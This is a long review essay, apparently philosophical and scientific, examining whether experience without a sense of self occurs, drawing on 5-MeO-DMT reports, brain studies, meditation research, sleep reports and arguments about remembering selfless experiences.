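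People who report losing their sense of self on psychedelics may have briefly lost consciousness at the peak, and remember only what came just before and after. But users describe light, terror and bliss as present after the self had gone, which is evidence against this. That reply is weaker for people who recall only a void. Letheby correctly says that we can't infer unconsciousness from the loss of all ordinary contents without assuming that experience needs such contents. But we still have little evidence that those people were experiencing anything.

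The sense of self may also have expanded instead of disappearing. Pollan writes that the explosion in his head grew "to become all that there was", which might describe a self that has lost its boundaries and taken in everything. Letheby doubts this, because someone who still felt like a self of any size would be unlikely to say that there was no thinker. He concedes that it is hard to decide conclusively between the two readings.

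Millière looks for reports that each of his six forms of self-consciousness was missing. Some users say they could not think at all, which would rule out thinking about themselves. In a survey of 515 users, 95 per cent reported some loss of their usual sense of space, and 88 per cent some loss of awareness of where they were. Other users stopped feeling their bodies, so they could not feel that they owned or moved them. Nearly all users describe themselves as passive, which suggests they had little sense of mental agency.

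Millière finds the sense of mental ownership the hardest to assess. He reasons that a person must distinguish herself from a sensation to experience it as her own, and some users say they could not. One wrote, "There was no self, nothing to separate me from the sensation."

Most of the reports Millière quotes describe the loss of only one or two forms, so the case for losing all six at once depends partly on combining different people's reports. He considers whether the forms might disappear one after another and never all together, but he thinks the reports make this implausible. Pollan's account describes the loss of more forms than most do. But it also includes a thought about death, and if Pollan was wondering whether he was dying, he was still thinking about himself.

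### What 411 reports contain

Day and Zahavi point out that Letheby and Millière relied on about 21 reports of 5-MeO-DMT and did not explain how they had chosen them. Day and Zahavi collected all 412 reports on the drug that were on Erowid on 23 December 2024. They left out three that did not describe the writer's own experience and added two from books that Letheby and Millière had cited, one of them Pollan's, for a total of 411. In 100 of the Erowid reports, the writer had also taken other drugs.

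Day read the reports several times and separated what the writers said about the experience itself from their later explanations of it. He then labelled every change in consciousness they described, without working from a fixed list, and picked out those that might involve a disruption or loss of self-consciousness. He sorted these by Millière's six forms and added a category for descriptions in which all self-consciousness might have been lost. Zahavi checked the labels and did not disagree with any.

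They found descriptions of ego dissolution in 223 reports (54 per cent). A report could count towards more than one of the categories below.

| Change described | Share of the 411 reports |
|---|---|
| Loss of location in space or time | 15.6% |
| Loss of bodily ownership or agency | 9.5% |
| Loss of cognitive self-consciousness | 5.6% |
| Loss of mental ownership or agency | 2.2% |
| Enhanced or expanded self-consciousness | 12.9% |
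| Extreme loss ("radically minimal" self-consciousness) | 16.8% |

Day and Zahavi added time to Millière's category of spatial self-consciousness, because many writers had lost track of when they were or felt outside time. They also found that a person can lose the ordinary sense of her body while still feeling it. One writer felt as if every nerve had been connected to the wrong place in the brain. Another described racing thoughts that "weren't really 'my thoughts'", much as people with depersonalization describe theirs. Sometimes the drug instead strengthened the sense of self, as for the writer who felt immersed in "an ocean of myself".

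The percentages for the separate forms are probably too low. Nobody asked the writers about each form, and a person who remembers losing the sense of her body may not think to mention that she had also stopped thinking about her plans. Day and Zahavi believe that people in the extreme cases had also lost cognitive self-consciousness, yet the extreme cases outnumber the cases counted under that form by three to one, so they evidently did not count each extreme case under every form.

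Still, the study confirms that people on 5-MeO-DMT can lose any of Millière's six forms. Day and Zahavi accept this, but unlike Letheby and Millière, they think the 69 extreme cases involve a "radically minimal" self-consciousness. These people had lost all sense of their name, body, past and location, and any control over their thoughts. On this view, they were still self-conscious but could not tell who they were, because they had nothing left to identify themselves by. This might also explain why some of them hesitate to write "I" about that time.

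The 69 people were counted because they described an extreme loss of self, not because they kept a minimal self. Letheby could use the same reports as evidence for his own view, so preferring one interpretation requires reasons beyond the reports themselves.

Day and Zahavi argue on conceptual grounds that no experience can lack for-me-ness, but they also give reasons based on the reports. Among the writers of these reports, only Pollan explains his terms. He calls the ego an "inner neurotic who insists on running the mental show", a guard who keeps him on task and decides which memories and feelings to let in. A person could lose this guard and still be thoroughly self-conscious. Pollan also says that he can't put the experience into words, and other writers say that they can't make sense of what happened or can barely remember it.

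These are good reasons not to take "I was no more" literally, but they don't favour a minimal self over no self. If the words are too vague to show that no self was left, they can't show that some of it remained either. Pollan's account of losing space, time and his body doesn't depend on what he means by "ego".

### Interviews after the drug wears off

Researchers can't ask anonymous writers on Erowid what they meant, or be sure what dose they took. Two studies from 2025 avoid the first problem by interviewing people on the same day as the experience. Both used microphenomenology, in which an interviewer takes a person back through the experience moment by moment and asks how each change came about, without suggesting answers.

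*Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness* (Timmermann, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 14 people who inhaled 5-MeO-DMT at ceremonies in the Netherlands and Spain. The researchers did not run the ceremonies or choose the doses, which averaged about 15 milligrams in the Netherlands and 29 in Spain. They divided the experience into six phases, though no phase occurred in everyone.

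After a rapid onset, some participants became absorbed in intense feelings. Then 43 per cent of participants entered an "abstract" phase, in which they had no thoughts and no ordinary sense of a body but were aware of some simple form. One described a rose-coloured pyramid that was felt rather than seen. Only four people (29 per cent) reached a state that the researchers call "everything/nothing", with no thought, space, time or distinct sensation. "There was no controller, or observer," one of them said. Ordinary experience then returned piece by piece, in an order that differed from person to person.

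In a careful interview within the hour, the same participant said both "I was not there" and "I was everything", which leaves it unclear whether the self had vanished or expanded. Timmermann and colleagues also leave this open, describing the bodily self in this state as either absent or "universal and featureless".

Ermakova, Dunbar and colleagues, including Millière, report a more controlled study in *Mapping the phenomenology of intranasal 5-MeO-DMT in psychedelic-naïve healthy adults* (2025). They interviewed 32 people who had never taken a psychedelic before and received 1 to 12 milligrams of 5-MeO-DMT through the nose, most of them in a placebo-controlled trial. At high doses, many participants lost awareness of their bodies or surroundings, stopped thinking or felt that they had no control. Even then, they generally kept a sense of self, and only a few described its complete dissolution.

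Total loss therefore seems to be uncommon, even with the drug supposed to produce it most reliably. People at the ceremonies inhaled larger doses, which may be why more of them lost so much. But larger doses also impair memory. In Spain, 63 per cent of participants could not recall parts of the peak or recalled them only with great difficulty, so some may have reached the everything/nothing state and been unable to describe it.

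The interviews add to the evidence that people can lose several forms of self-consciousness at once and so enter states that are at least partially selfless. In the abstract phase, for example, participants had no thoughts about themselves and no recognisable body, but they still experienced a shape.

### Does terror need a sense of self?

Many people in the extreme cases felt panic, confusion or ecstasy. Day and Zahavi find it hard to see how anyone could respond emotionally to losing the self unless the experience mattered to *someone*. They quote the philosopher Forde, who asks who was terrified if Pollan was seized by terror, and whether perceiving a threat to his well-being doesn't imply some sense of self-preservation. They compare the state to waking in a dark room with complete amnesia, unable to move.

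Letheby can't answer this argument by dismissing the terror and bliss as mistakes of memory, because they are his best evidence that these people were conscious at the peak. If emotion requires a sense of self, they are also evidence that a sense of self remained.

But the argument works only if emotion requires a *sense* of self, not just a subject. Everyone in this debate can agree that if there was terror, someone was terrified, and that this was Michael Pollan. It doesn't follow that he was aware of himself at the time. A man absorbed in music may be deeply moved by it without thinking of himself or noticing where he is sitting. The music matters to him, in the sense that it makes him feel something, but he need not be aware that he is the one it matters to.

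Fear is a harder case than delight, because we normally fear things as dangers to ourselves. When a lorry's horn sounds behind a cyclist, she hears the lorry as coming towards *her*. She may have no time to think about herself, but she senses where she is in relation to the lorry. That sense is part of her experience, not just a self-representation in her brain.

Pollan had lost his sense of place, so his terror can't have been like the cyclist's. It might have been a fear of dying, as his thought about death suggests, and a fear of one's own death is about oneself. Or it might have been terror with no object. It began before the "I" disappeared, and a feeling can outlast its cause. People who wake from a nightmare sometimes stay afraid after forgetting what frightened them. A writer quoted by Day and Zahavi says, "I was not me, I was nothing but undefinable fear", which sounds more like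 terror with no object.

Bliss supports their argument even less, since a person can feel wonderful without thinking that anything is at stake for her. Timmermann and colleagues also found that some participants had strong feelings that seemed unconnected with their own lives. One participant, who "didn't really exist as a person", felt identical with the emotions and the energy in the body.

The comparison with amnesia doesn't help either. Someone who wakes in a dark room with no memories has forgotten her identity, but she is plainly self-conscious, because she still knows that she exists, feels the bed under her and wonders who she is. The two sides disagree about whether people in the extreme cases had even a bare awareness of existing, so using the comparison assumes what it is meant to support.

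The emotions show that there was a subject who had an experience and, in some cases, perhaps feared for himself. They don't show that every extreme case included self-consciousness beyond for-me-ness, the mere presence of an experience to the person having it. The disagreement with Millière is then mostly about words, because he now accepts that for-me-ness is universal but doesn't count it as self-consciousness. The disagreement with Letheby is more substantial, because he thinks that for-me-ness can disappear too.

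### What changes in the brain?

Letheby uses brain research to answer the suspicion that users make up their reports of self-loss afterwards. He cites several studies in which ego dissolution accompanied changes in brain networks that other evidence links to the sense of self. These findings make pure invention unlikely, but they don't show how complete the loss was. Psychedelics also have many other effects at the same time, so a brain change that accompanies self-loss may correspond to one of those instead.

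Brain activity linked to ego dissolution may instead reflect changes in perception. Millière describes a study in which 15 people received psilocybin by injection and rated 22 statements about its effects. The researchers looked for groups of ratings that rose and fell together, and used the largest group as their measure of ego dissolution. This group included "I lost all sense of ego", but also "I saw geometric patterns" and "My imagination was extremely vivid". A brain region whose activity followed this measure could therefore have been responding to the geometric patterns people saw.

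A scanning study of DMT separates perception from the self a little better. In *Dynamic medial parietal and hippocampal deactivations under DMT relate to sympathetic output*, 14 volunteers received DMT and, separately, a placebo. Just after the DMT injection, activity fell in the hippocampus and the medial parietal cortex, an area that includes the precuneus. These falls were related to changes in the sense of time, space and self. The medial parietal location fits the effects of stimulating the anterior precuneus. Hallucinations were related to increased activity in a different region, the upper temporal lobe. But the falls were also related to sympathetic output, the nerve signals that speed up the heart when a person is alarmed or excited, so they might reflect bodily arousal as much as any loss of self.

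Recordings of the brain's electrical activity capture faster changes than scans do, but are no easier to interpret. Irrmischer, Aqil and colleagues (2025), in *DMT-Induced Shifts in Criticality Correlate with Self-Dissolution*, analysed recordings from 27 people given both DMT and a placebo. In an ordinary waking brain, the strength of a rhythm at one moment helps to predict its strength many seconds later. The team measured this with an exponent that is 0.5 when earlier strength has no influence on later strength and approaches 1 as the influence lasts longer. Values near 1 are consistent with criticality, a state in which activity fluctuates on many scales. DMT lowered the exponent by 0.09 for the alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles a second) and by 0.06 for the slower theta rhythm.

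The more the exponent fell, the more strongly people agreed that their usual sense of self or "ego" had disintegrated. The correlation was −0.61 for theta and −0.56 for alpha, which is fairly strong for a study of this kind. But the team measured self-loss only with that one statement, after the session, and the statement uses the same vague terms as the Ego-Dissolution Inventory. Doses also ranged from 7 to 20 milligrams, and a higher dose is likely to disturb brain rhythms more and intensify the whole experience, including its effects on the self.

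Emotion may partly explain the results of the largest study. In *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues (2026) gave psilocybin to 62 people who had never taken a psychedelic. They scanned the participants' brains before the drug and about 80 minutes after it, while the participants rested, meditated, listened to music and watched a film. They then used a machine-learning program to identify which of the four activities a person was doing from their brain activity. The program was more accurate for people who had stronger mystical experiences (a correlation of 0.64). In these people, each activity had a more distinct pattern in the brain.

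This pattern was associated with *pleasant* experiences of losing the self and its boundaries, but not with unpleasant states. If it were the neural basis of self-loss in general, it should also appear when people lose their sense of self in terror. Perhaps the frightened participants lost less of their sense of self. If not, the pattern may have more to do with feeling happily connected to one's surroundings than with having no self.

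There is less evidence on 5-MeO-DMT itself. *Complex slow waves in the human brain under 5-MeO-DMT* (2025) reports brain recordings from 29 people before and after they inhaled 12 milligrams. The drug strengthened the brain's slow waves and disorganised them, so that they no longer travelled forwards and backwards across the cortex. Strong slow waves also occur in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. They may therefore be related to being cut off from the surroundings, or to a lower level of consciousness, as critics suggested about the slow rhythm in the man who felt pulled out of the pilot's chair.

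Timmermann and colleagues tried to compare people who had lost the self completely with people who had kept some of it. In the group as a whole, 5-MeO-DMT weakened the alpha rhythm across the head and the faster beta rhythm at the back. The researchers found no difference between the two kinds of participant. But five of the 14 recordings were unusable, and the researchers averaged the rest over five minutes, though the peak may have lasted for only part of that time.

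Even a correlate free of these problems would have limited value for explaining the sense of self. Millière points out that studying the loss of the sense of self may reveal what it needs, but is less likely to reveal what is enough to produce it.

It would help most to know exactly when a person lost the sense of self. Researchers could then compare that moment with the moments just before, when the drug was already acting and the person was already frightened or elated. Timmermann and colleagues recommend asking people about their experience while it is happening. This is feasible in the milder phases, but people in the everything/nothing state had no thoughts and were cut off from the room, so they could hardly have answered a question or pressed a button.

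## Do meditation and sleep produce experience with no self in it?

People who inhale 5-MeO-DMT lose control of their experience within seconds, and many can't remember its peak. Experienced meditators can reach unusual states without drugs, repeatedly and sometimes on request, so researchers can compare these states with others in the same person. But many meditators belong to traditions that teach that the self is an illusion, and have spent thousands of hours training to see it that way, so their expectations may influence what they report. Most sleepers have no such training, but they can seldom describe their experience until they wake up.

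### Awareness with little or nothing in it

In *The Elephant and the Blind*, Metzinger (2024) asks what the simplest kind of conscious experience is. He calls it minimal phenomenal experience (MPE), and in 2019 he founded a network of researchers to study it. According to *MPE discussion paper* (2019), many traditional theories hold that this experience is present in all others and underlies them. If so, a good model of it would solve the problem of consciousness, and its neural correlate could be a marker of consciousness in general. But the simplest experience might not be part of the others at all, just as the shortest sentence in a language is not part of all the longer ones.

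Metzinger's main candidate for experience without a self is what meditators call pure awareness, a wakeful, clear and silent state. One meditator described it "as if the pause between thoughts grows very long, but without waiting." Metzinger's working hypothesis is that consciousness can continue without thought, perception, a sense of time or place, or any experience of a body. He also claims that it can continue without a first-person perspective.

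In early 2020, Metzinger, Alex Gamma and their colleagues put a 92-item questionnaire about pure awareness online. More than 3,500 people from 57 countries responded, and 1,403 of them gave usable data. Their average age was 52, and over three quarters meditated regularly. Respondents could also describe an episode in their own words, and 841 of these descriptions were usable. Nearly half called themselves spiritual but not religious, or spiritual but not affiliated, so the descriptions don't come only from people repeating the doctrine of their faith, though people can pick up the same ideas from a secular teacher.

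The survey's instructions asked for experiences of "awareness of awareness itself", so we can't use its results to tell how common such experiences are, or whether people would have described them this way without being prompted. Participants could report episodes in which only awareness remained, but also ones with other contents, such as feeling unusually conscious while watching a river.

The second woman may have had a non-dual experience. Someone who hears a bell normally experiences herself as here and the bell as over there. In non-dual awareness, she still hears the bell but doesn't experience herself as a listener separate from the sound. Josipovic (2025), in *Without birth, without death*, uses "non-dual awareness" whether or not the experience contains anything besides awareness, and "pure awareness" only when it contains nothing else. Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues (2025), in *Mindfulness,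 cognition, and long-term meditators*, distinguish the two further. They think a subtle division between subject and object survives in experiences of pure consciousness, because the meditator is attending to consciousness itself. On their view, a person could lose all thoughts and perceptions and still experience herself as separate from the consciousness she is attending to.

Josipovic compares non-dual awareness to a mirror that reflects whatever is in front of it. He thinks this awareness also knows itself without using concepts, and that it is present in every experience but usually hidden by our habit of dividing experience into subject and object. He considers logical arguments against it largely irrelevant because it doesn't work through concepts. That may be true of how a meditator comes to recognise the state, but the claim that everyone has this awareness all the time, mostly without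 noticing, still needs evidence. A meditator's report of recognising it can't establish that it was there beforehand.

If meditators describe pure awareness accurately, it lacks most of Millière's six forms of self-consciousness, since it includes no thoughts, body or location. Someone with non-dual awareness of a bell may lose fewer of these forms. She might still feel her feet on the floor, though no longer as the boundary of a self. The awareness of awareness that remains in both cases is not self-consciousness in Millière's strict sense.

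### Asking meditators to let go of the self

Dor-Ziderman, Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues (2013), in *Mindfulness-induced selflessness*, recorded the brains' magnetic fields in 12 people who had practised Vipassana, a form of Buddhist mindfulness meditation, for an average of 11,225 hours. They followed each of three instructions for 30 seconds, three times in a row. The first was to think about what characterised them, the second was to experience what was happening *to them* at that moment, and the third was to experience what was happening "when you are not in the center".

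The researchers meant the first instruction to evoke the narrative self and the second to evoke Gallagher's version of the minimal self, which includes a sense of owning and directing one's present experience. They hoped the third would remove even this.

When the participants stopped thinking about their own characters and paid attention to the present, fast gamma activity (60 to 80 cycles a second) fell, mainly towards the front of the brain. When they also tried to take themselves out of the centre of their experience, the slower beta rhythm (13 to 25 cycles a second) fell in several regions, including the precuneus, the posterior cingulate and the parietal lobes.

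The participants rated their success with the third instruction at 8 out of 10 on average, but only four of the twelve described an experience that seemed to have no owner. One of them said, "There was an experience but it had no address." Another four described changes in their bodies, senses or surroundings, such as feeling that they had stepped back and were looking at themselves from behind. The last four mostly felt quieter and more relaxed. Someone who sees herself from behind still has a sense of where she is, as Ehrsson's volunteers did, and someone who is relaxed may not have lost any form of self-consciousness.

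The team asked 12 outsiders to sort the descriptions and dropped two that the outsiders disagreed on. It then compared the four people who had described an ownerless experience with the other six. Beta activity differed between the two groups in the left thalamus and the right inferior parietal lobule. That lobule includes the angular gyrus, where electrical current had caused an out-of-body experience in 2002. But the four had also meditated the most, so the difference may have come from their years of practice.

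MindBlog (2026) argues that theories of non-dual awareness are based on studies as small as this one, and that such studies typically compare meditation with rest, a poor baseline because long-term meditators may rest differently from other people. The criticism of size is fair, but the one about rest doesn't apply to these results because Dor-Ziderman and colleagues compared the three instructions with one another.

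The same research group later interviewed 46 experienced meditators about what happened when they let the feeling of a boundary between themselves and the world dissolve (Nave, Trautwein and colleagues, 2021, *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation*). The researchers described the changes by six features: location, agency, first-person perspective, attention, bodily sensation and emotional tone. These tended to change together, as if along a single scale from an intact boundary to a dissolved one. The boundary dissolved most deeply in people who passively let go instead of directing their attention.

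In the full-body illusions, by contrast, felt location and ownership could change separately. The interviews make it more plausible that many forms of self-consciousness could disappear together, which Millière needs for his argument that some experiences lack all of them. They don't show that the features are one and the same, because letting go might relax several independent systems at once.

*Decoding the Self* describes the brain recordings from this line of work. In *Self-specific processing in the meditating brain*, Dor-Ziderman, Ataria and colleagues (2016) first studied one meditator, then used data from ten others. Fynn-Mathis Trautwein and colleagues later recorded 46 meditators both while they dissolved the boundary and while they kept it, which is a better comparison than rest. In both studies, beta activity fell in posterior medial cortex and other regions as the boundary dissolved.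 Stimulating posterior medial cortex had previously made patients feel that they were floating or detached.

The later studies match the 2013 experiment only approximately, because their largest fall was at 27 cycles a second, just above the range that Dor-Ziderman and colleagues had counted as beta. In a further analysis of Trautwein's recordings, the brain's signals were more varied during dissolution than at rest. They usually become less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so the meditators had probably not just become drowsy.

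Saketh, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators*, looked for a sign of non-duality in the timing of brain activity. They compared a brain signal with a delayed copy of itself and measured how long the delay had to be for the match to fall to half its maximum. This delay is usually longer when people turn their attention inwards than when they attend to something outside. The researchers reasoned that it should be about the same in both cases for someone who no longer separates inner from outer.

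They recorded brain activity through scalp electrodes while people watched their breath with their eyes closed, and again while the same people did a visual task with their eyes open. The main comparison included 31 advanced meditators from the Isha Yoga tradition, 22 novices and 20 people who did not meditate. The time was clearly longer during breath-watching than during the task in the novices and the non-meditators. It was also longer in the advanced meditators, but the difference was too small to be reliable, and there was no sign of a difference in a separate group of 43 experts. People with a smaller difference tended to report more non-duality after watching their breath. The correlation was −0.31 across 53 people. It was −0.40 among the 19 advanced meditators with both measures, but this second correlation was not statistically significant.

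The replication makes it likely that long practice goes with a smaller difference in timing between the two tasks. The evidence linking this difference to experience is weaker. Advanced meditators differed from the others only while watching their breath, when the time was shorter than usual, perhaps because they watched more alertly. Participants also rated non-duality only for the breath-watching, so we don't know whether the advanced meditators felt any less separate from the pictures in the visual task. Similar timing in two activities doesn't imply that a person experiences no boundary between herself and the world.

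### Vivid experience in a nearly silent cortex

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory predicts that pure awareness could occur while very few neurons are firing. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on how active they are. A neuron that is silent but able to fire still makes a difference, because the neurons connected to it would have behaved differently if it had fired. A neuron that an anaesthetic has disabled makes no such difference, because it could not have fired.

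If nearly all the neurons in the relevant part of the cortex are quiet but ready to fire, they still constrain what their neighbours do. The network therefore keeps its structure of causes and effects, which the theory identifies with the experience. But it lacks the activity that would fill the experience with particular sights, sounds and thoughts, so the person should have an experience that is vivid but nearly empty. Most other theories do not predict this, because they tie consciousness to some kind of neural activity.

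The neurologist Melanie Boly, Tononi and their colleagues tested the prediction in long-term meditators. They studied a state they call pure presence, which they describe as a vast, vivid luminosity without objects, thoughts or a self. *Neural correlates of pure consciousness*, a page from the project's funder, Tiny Blue Dot, explains that few people can reach this state reliably and that brain scanners make deep absorption difficult. The team therefore used caps with 256 electrodes and recorded people from the Tibetan Vajrayana and Zen traditions towards the end of a retreat.

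The preprint *Neural correlates of pure presence* (2024) reports that electrical brain activity was lower during pure presence than when the same people's minds wandered during meditation. The drop was most consistent in the gamma range, at 30 to 45 cycles a second, and was especially marked in posteromedial cortex. Activity was also lower than when they watched a film, imagined one or thought actively. Gamma activity rose during phases with vivid perceptual content. Slow waves were much weaker in pure presence than in dreamless sleep, so the meditators had not just fallen asleep. In the 2026 editorial *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, Boly calls pure presence perhaps the most striking example of consciousness separated from function.

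The results fit the prediction, but they don't show that the cortex was nearly silent. Scalp electrodes mainly detect large groups of neurons active in sync, so neurons firing out of sync can leave little trace. Scalp and face muscles also produce electrical signals in the gamma range, so a meditator's relaxing face may look like reduced brain activity.

Low activity by itself wouldn't single out integrated information theory either. The brain has less to process when someone isn't thinking or perceiving anything, so most theories would allow for some fall in activity. Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation*, had already found reduced activity in 50 meditators recorded in a state of "thoughtless emptiness". They interpreted it as less processing in people who remained fully conscious.

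*Pure awareness, entropy, and the foundation of perception* (2026) offers a different explanation. In its model, the brain interprets input at several levels, from simple sensations up to concepts, and minimal experience arises when it gives most weight to the lower levels. Concepts fade and the person perceives something simpler and less ordered, but the lower levels remain active. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to record directly from neurons during pure presence. Electrodes implanted for epilepsy could do this, but few patients who have them are accomplished meditators.

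In pure presence, thoughts and perceptions disappear along with the sense of self, and the fall in posteromedial activity might accompany any of these losses. The state is therefore not ideal for finding the brain basis of the sense of self. It would be more informative to compare two people hearing the same bell, one who feels like a separate listener and one who doesn't, or the same person on two such occasions.

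### Dreams without a body

In some dreams, the dreamer has no body. *Nothingness Is All There Is* (Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues, 2022) quotes a report from earlier research in which the dreamer was "inside a gigantic photocopying machine" but couldn't see themselves, because they existed only as a mind. The dreamer also said "I was the machine". This person had lost the ordinary sense of owning a body but still felt located inside the machine and identified with it.

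The philosopher Jennifer Windt uses dreams like this one to argue that a minimal self doesn't require a body. She describes a dream as an immersive hallucination of a world with a "here" and a "now" at its centre. The dreamer has a minimal self if she experiences herself as being at that centre, which can be a point without size. This requires less than the minimal self that Blanke and Metzinger described in 2009, but it still involves being in a place. Windt also suggests that some experiences in dreamless sleep may lack even a sense of place, and consist only of a present moment and a sense of time passing.

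Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues looked for experiences in sleep that seemed to have no object. From 573 survey respondents, they chose 18 to interview at length, and they analysed 12 reports with a phase that participants described as nothingness or a void. Four people entered this phase when a lucid dream dissolved, one after jumping in the air and another after shouting at a dream character. Five entered it as they fell asleep, often after a relaxation exercise, and three suddenly found themselves in it with no memory of what came before.

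Most of the 12 still felt present. One person felt that they *were* the void, and another felt like a speck of light. Five felt that they were somewhere in the nothingness but couldn't say where. Several tried to stay aware or explore the state, so they had not lost all sense of agency, and eight knew at the time that they were conscious. These experiences had few of the usual contents, but they were only partially selfless by the standard of Millière's six forms.

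Two people reported no sense of location. One identified with a sphere of light and called it "a different me". The other was aware only of a rhythmic tapping, with no sense of being the person who felt it. This participant said it "felt like the tapping itself felt itself" and took it to have been their own experience only afterwards. Among the sleep reports, this may be the best candidate for experience with no self at all. But the participant also said the tapping was inside the chest, which suggests they may have had some awareness of a body. They may also have added the chest later, to explain what the tapping had been like.

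The interviews may have made the sense of self seem more common than it was. The interviewers tried to avoid preconceptions, but one of them asked a participant whether they were present *in* a light or looking *at* it, and both options assume the participant had a location in the experience. Also, nobody recorded the participants' brain activity, so some may have been drowsy rather than asleep, and light or sound from the bedroom may have entered the experience.

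### When people report nothing at all

Someone who says "there was nothing" may mean that they experienced a void, that they had no experience, or that they can't remember one. The sleepers described light, tapping or contentment, so they probably experienced something. Some advanced meditators say they can stop experiencing altogether.

Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, studied three male meditators, aged 32, 46 and 66, who estimated they had meditated for between 9,000 and 35,000 hours. Meditators enter extended cessation on purpose and later report having had no experience during it. The state is modelled on *nirodha samāpatti*, which some Buddhist traditions regard as the highest attainment in meditation. Yang and colleagues distinguish it sharply from non-dual awareness, in which experience continues.

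Each man lay in a 7-tesla brain scanner for three 15-minute runs. He decided beforehand to stay in cessation for about 15 minutes each time, and pressed a button as he went in and again when he came out. The researchers discarded the first and last minute of each period. For comparison, the men silently recalled the past week or counted down from 10,000 in fives. The researchers avoided a resting condition because experienced meditators might have started to meditate.

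Yang and colleagues measured how closely the signals from neighbouring points in the brain rose and fell together. During cessation, this local synchrony was higher in visual and other posterior cortex, part of the right prefrontal cortex and brainstem areas that regulate the body. It was lower in the left insula, the hippocampus, parts of the prefrontal cortex and several other brainstem areas. They conclude that consciousness can stop without a general shutdown of the brain. They suggest that activity in sensory areas continues but is cut off from the regions that normally turn it into experience.

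That conclusion depends on the evidence that consciousness stopped. The men answered a questionnaire about how they typically experience cessation, and two of them answered it only after the scans, so we can't use their answers to establish what happened in a particular run. When the researchers compared the brain changes with a large database of earlier scans, the closest matches included attention and visual perception. These matches would also fit a state of absorbed attention that the men later forgot, although, as the researchers point out, local synchrony is not the same as experience. One man, who used a different method to enter cessation, showed changes in the opposite direction in some regions. With only three people, the effects of cessation are hard to separate from those of technique.

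The men's descriptions of coming out of cessation are more relevant to the sense of self. They typically had a clear awareness of nothing in particular, without memories of their lives or a feeling of separation from their surroundings. For two of the men, thought usually returned first, then bodily sensation and finally inner speech. If they remember this correctly, they were conscious for a short time before much of their ordinary sense of self came back. The scans don't show what happened in the brain at that point, because the researchers discarded the last minute before the button press to avoid mixing other states into the cessation data.

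People who don't meditate also report moments when their minds are blank. In *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025) gave 62 people a dull task in which they pressed a button for every digit except 3, or for every face except a smiling one. About once a minute, the researchers interrupted them and asked what had just been on their minds. In 16 per cent of cases, participants said their minds had been blank. Just before these reports, they had responded more slowly and missed more items than when they were concentrating or daydreaming.

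The researchers could tell from the brain recordings whether people had just seen a face or a digit when they were concentrating or daydreaming, but not when their minds were blank. During blanks, a later brain response to the pictures that some scientists regard as a sign of conscious perception also disappeared, and distant regions of the cortex shared less information. Munoz-Musat and colleagues conclude that mind blanking may be a real gap in the contents of consciousness while people are awake.

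The recordings are good evidence that people with blank minds took in less of what was on the screen, but weaker evidence that they experienced nothing, because someone can stop noticing pictures and still feel tired or feel the chair under her. Even when their minds were blank, participants pressed the button for more than 80 per cent of the items that required it, so they were still processing some of what they saw. Scientists also disagree about whether the brain response that was missing normally reflects conscious perception or only the later process of reporting it.

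Some people who report a blank mind may have had an experience and forgotten it. Participants could answer "don't remember" instead of saying that their minds had been blank, and they did so in 2.6 per cent of cases. The researchers counted these answers as mind blanking. There were too few to explain the overall results, but someone who forgot an experience might not realise it, and would then say that her mind had been blank. People are less likely to forget an experience when asked within seconds than when asked after 15 minutes, but they can forget a dream within seconds of waking.

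In extended cessation, researchers can't shorten the delay in the same way, because a meditator who answered a question would no longer be in the state. Brain scans don't settle whether experience was absent or forgotten either. Yang and colleagues found lower local synchrony in the hippocampus, which helps to form memories. We might expect this if the men had no experience to remember, or if they had one and failed to store it. Shinozuka and Sacchet (2025) set out to compare cessation with known signs of unconsciousness, such as a loss of variety in the brain's signals. If cessation had the same signs as deep sleep or anaesthesia, a real absence of experience would be more likely. But researchers identified those signs partly from people who woke up and reported nothing, and some of those people may have forgotten their experiences too.

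## Can an experience without a self be remembered and reported?

Nearly all the evidence for experience without a self comes from people who describe it afterwards. They say there was no "me", but also that the experience was theirs. Metzinger, who later collected reports of pure awareness, wrote in *Being No One* (2003) that reports of having no self are a "performative self-contradiction", because the speaker denies something she has to assume in order to speak.

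Part of the problem is only the wording. In *Selfless Memories*, Millière and Newen (2022) imagine that Mary says, "When I was meditating, I did not exist." Replacing the pronoun with her name gives "When Mary was meditating, Mary did not exist", which is absurd, since Mary was there meditating. She presumably means that she had no *sense* of herself, just as a meditator who says there was no time means that she had no sense of time passing. That claim is not contradictory, but it is harder to explain how she could remember such an experience.

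### The memory paradox

A woman who remembers giving a lecture last week doesn't just picture a lecture hall. She remembers being there herself. The Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti, who lived in the sixth and seventh centuries, argued that anyone who remembers an object also remembers perceiving it, and so must have been conscious of herself at the time. Millière and Newen set out the modern version of this argument roughly as follows:

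1. A person who reports a selfless experience says that she had it, and that she was not conscious of herself in any way while she had it.
2. She can accurately remember and report an experience as one she had only if she was conscious of herself while having it.
3. So if she really had a selfless experience, she could not later remember and report it accurately as hers.
4. So reports of selfless experiences are at least partly wrong, and we can't trust them.

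The conclusion implies that nobody could reliably report an experience without a self, but it doesn't rule out such experiences. It also leaves open how wrong the reports are. Mary may have had roughly the experience she describes and be mistaken only about the missing self, or she may have unintentionally made the whole thing up.

### What memory adds

Millière and Newen reject premise 2 because of how memory works. On the view they adopt, the brain stores only a sparse outline, or gist, of a past episode. When a person recalls the episode, her brain fills out the gist with other things she knows, and she reports on the resulting scene. The scene may therefore contain things that the original experience did not.

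A memory can involve the self in two ways. First, the remembered experience may include a sense of one's body, as when the lecturer remembers how the lectern felt under her hands. Second, she takes the event to have involved her, and the memory to come from her own experience and not from a video. Millière and Newen think people normally add the second kind of involvement when they recall an event. If so, someone could add it to the memory of an experience that had no self in it.

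They cite a patient, R.B., to show that these elements can separate. After a head injury, he could still recall earlier scenes from his life in vivid detail and knew that he had been there, but the scenes felt "as if they happened to someone else". His case shows that the feeling that a memory is one's own isn't simply copied from the original experience, but not that people can have this feeling about an experience that lacked a self.

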